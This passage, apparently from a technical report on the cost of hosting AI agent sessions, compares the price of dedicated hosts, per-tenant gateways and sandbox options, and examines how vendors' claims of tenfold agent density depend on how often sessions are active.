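None of these five price lists includes a separate charge for turning off the processor's second threads, which can reduce computing power by up to 30%. If a platform raised its processor price by 43% to make up for that loss, the session would cost $1.41 more. But hosts full of waiting agents usually run out of memory before processor time, in which case losing the threads costs almost nothing. AWS's Arm-based Graviton processors run only one thread per core, so they have no second threads to turn off. AgentCore's Arm processors are also 15% cheaper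 than its x86 ones.

For ordinary Lambda functions, AWS charges extra to reserve a sandbox for one tenant instead of reusing it for others. The charge is $0.000167 per GB of memory each time AWS creates such a sandbox, about the price of running it for ten seconds. In AWS's example, a platform with 1,000 tenants and ten million calls a month pays $33.40 for this on top of $335 in other charges.

### A host or a gateway for each tenant

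Giving each tenant a separate machine costs far more than a shared service. Suppose a tenant has only the one session from the worked case. The smallest machine in AWS's example costs $117.50 a month, and the tenant uses one-seventh of it for 9% of the time. The bill is 22 times the $5.38 for a shared service and about twice the $59.62 for leaving the session on all month, so the separate machine more than cancels the saving from scale-to-zero.

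The operator could run the machine only during the session. That would cost $10.61 for 65 hours, still twice the shared price, and the user would have to wait for a whole machine to start. The machine would also still be a virtual machine on hardware that other AWS customers may be using.

With 22 such sessions, the tenant's bill for shared hosting would equal the price of the machine. On average, six of the 22 would be running at once during an eight-hour day, leaving only one place free. A tenant with that many sessions can have its own host for little or no extra money, though its users may sometimes have to wait for a place.

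Microsoft's Dedicated plan guarantees that no one else shares a customer's machines. The customer pays a management fee and also pays for all provisioned processors and memory, including any their apps don't use.

Fixed groups of tenants are much cheaper. In the earlier example, they needed about 50% more machines than a fully shared pool, which would raise the $2.12 share of self-hosted workers to $3.18.

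A pair of always-on 100 MB gateways for each tenant costs $2.33 a month at E2B's memory price. If 20 tenants share a pair that uses twice as much memory, each pays 23 cents. Huici's *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* describes Unikraft's alternative, which runs each agent's gateway in its own microVM and puts it to sleep with the agent. Running the original pair for 65 hours a month instead of 720 would cost 21 cents, so the tenant gets separate gateways for about the price of sharing. However, the agent can't make its first call until the gateway wakes, which is acceptable only if the gateway starts in milliseconds, as Unikraft claims.

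AWS charges per call for its shared gateway. At nine calls a burst, this session would make 5,400 calls a month, which would cost 3 cents, plus 14 cents if AWS checked each call against a policy.

| Added protection for a tenant with one session | Extra cost per month, on a bill of $5.38 |
|---|---|
| Kata's memory and processor overhead | $0.95 |
| Second processor threads turned off | Up to $1.41 |
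| Separate pair of gateways, always on | $2.33 |
| Separate host, always on | $112.12 |

### What "10 times denser" means

kagent advertises ten times the density of standard container runtimes, and Agent Substrate's README reports more than 30 sessions per worker in the project's demonstration. Neither figure comes with a level of activity, and without one a density claim says very little.

Suspending a session that is on for a fraction *a* of the time can increase density by at most a factor of 1 ÷ *a* compared with keeping it always on. The session in the worked case does 30 minutes of work a day, so *a* is 2.1% and the limit is 48 times. With the five-minute delay, *a* rises to 9% and the limit falls to 11 times. If all the users also work the same eight hours, *a* is 27% during those hours and the limit is 3.7 times. An operator could therefore claim an improvement of 48 times or less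 than four times for the same agents. All these limits assume that the operator keeps no spare slots.

To fit 10 times as many sessions on the same workers, sessions have to be on less than 10% of the time, which is realistic for agents that wait for people. Fitting 30 times as many requires less than 3.3%, and so either very short delays before idle sessions are turned off or many abandoned sessions. kagent's website demonstrates 144 agents on four workers, or 36 per worker, but only four of the agents are running.

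Williams and Linde report 3.5 times greater density and up to 75% lower cost per agent, but these figures also depend on the baseline. Their densest set-up suspended idle agents and ran 274 agents in gVisor on the machine that had held 61 in microVMs. Without suspending agents, gVisor held 88, so suspension accounts for a 3.1-fold increase. The rest of the gain came from switching to gVisor, which Google itself describes as a weaker sandbox.

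In the same test, the machine held 274 agents when starts could take up to five seconds. Keeping enough sandboxes warm to start agents in under a second during a surge reduced that to 133, which roughly doubled the cost per agent.

Other density tests allow much longer waits. Agent Sandbox reports that moving idle memory to a local disk raised the number of ordinary browser containers on one machine from 120 to 200. All 200 eventually worked, but the slowest 1% took at least 268 seconds to become ready, long enough that a user would consider them broken. With 120 containers, the slowest 1% took at least 58 seconds.

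Agent Substrate's developers considered the same technique in June because memory is scarce and full snapshots take longer to save when a session holds more memory. In *Apologies for the confusion around atelet/ateom topics this week*, Hockin (2026) reports that agents responded 20–30% sooner after a resume on physical servers, but much later under nested virtualization. The team kept full snapshots because the gain didn't justify the added complexity.

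Raising density also has diminishing returns. Ten times the density cuts worker costs by 90%, and 30 times cuts them by 97%. Meanwhile, snapshot costs grow, because reaching a higher density usually means suspending sessions during shorter pauses. On Lambda MicroVMs, suspending the session in the worked example as soon as it pauses cuts its running time by a factor of 48, but its bill by a factor of only 11.

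Huici makes the largest claim, that one ordinary server can hold hundreds of thousands of sleeping agents, though the comparison is marked as illustrative. This is possible because sleeping agents need only storage, but 200,000 of them at 2 GB each would fill 400 TB. If each worked 30 minutes a day, like the session above, about 4,200 would be awake at any moment, and together they would need more than 8,000 GiB of memory.
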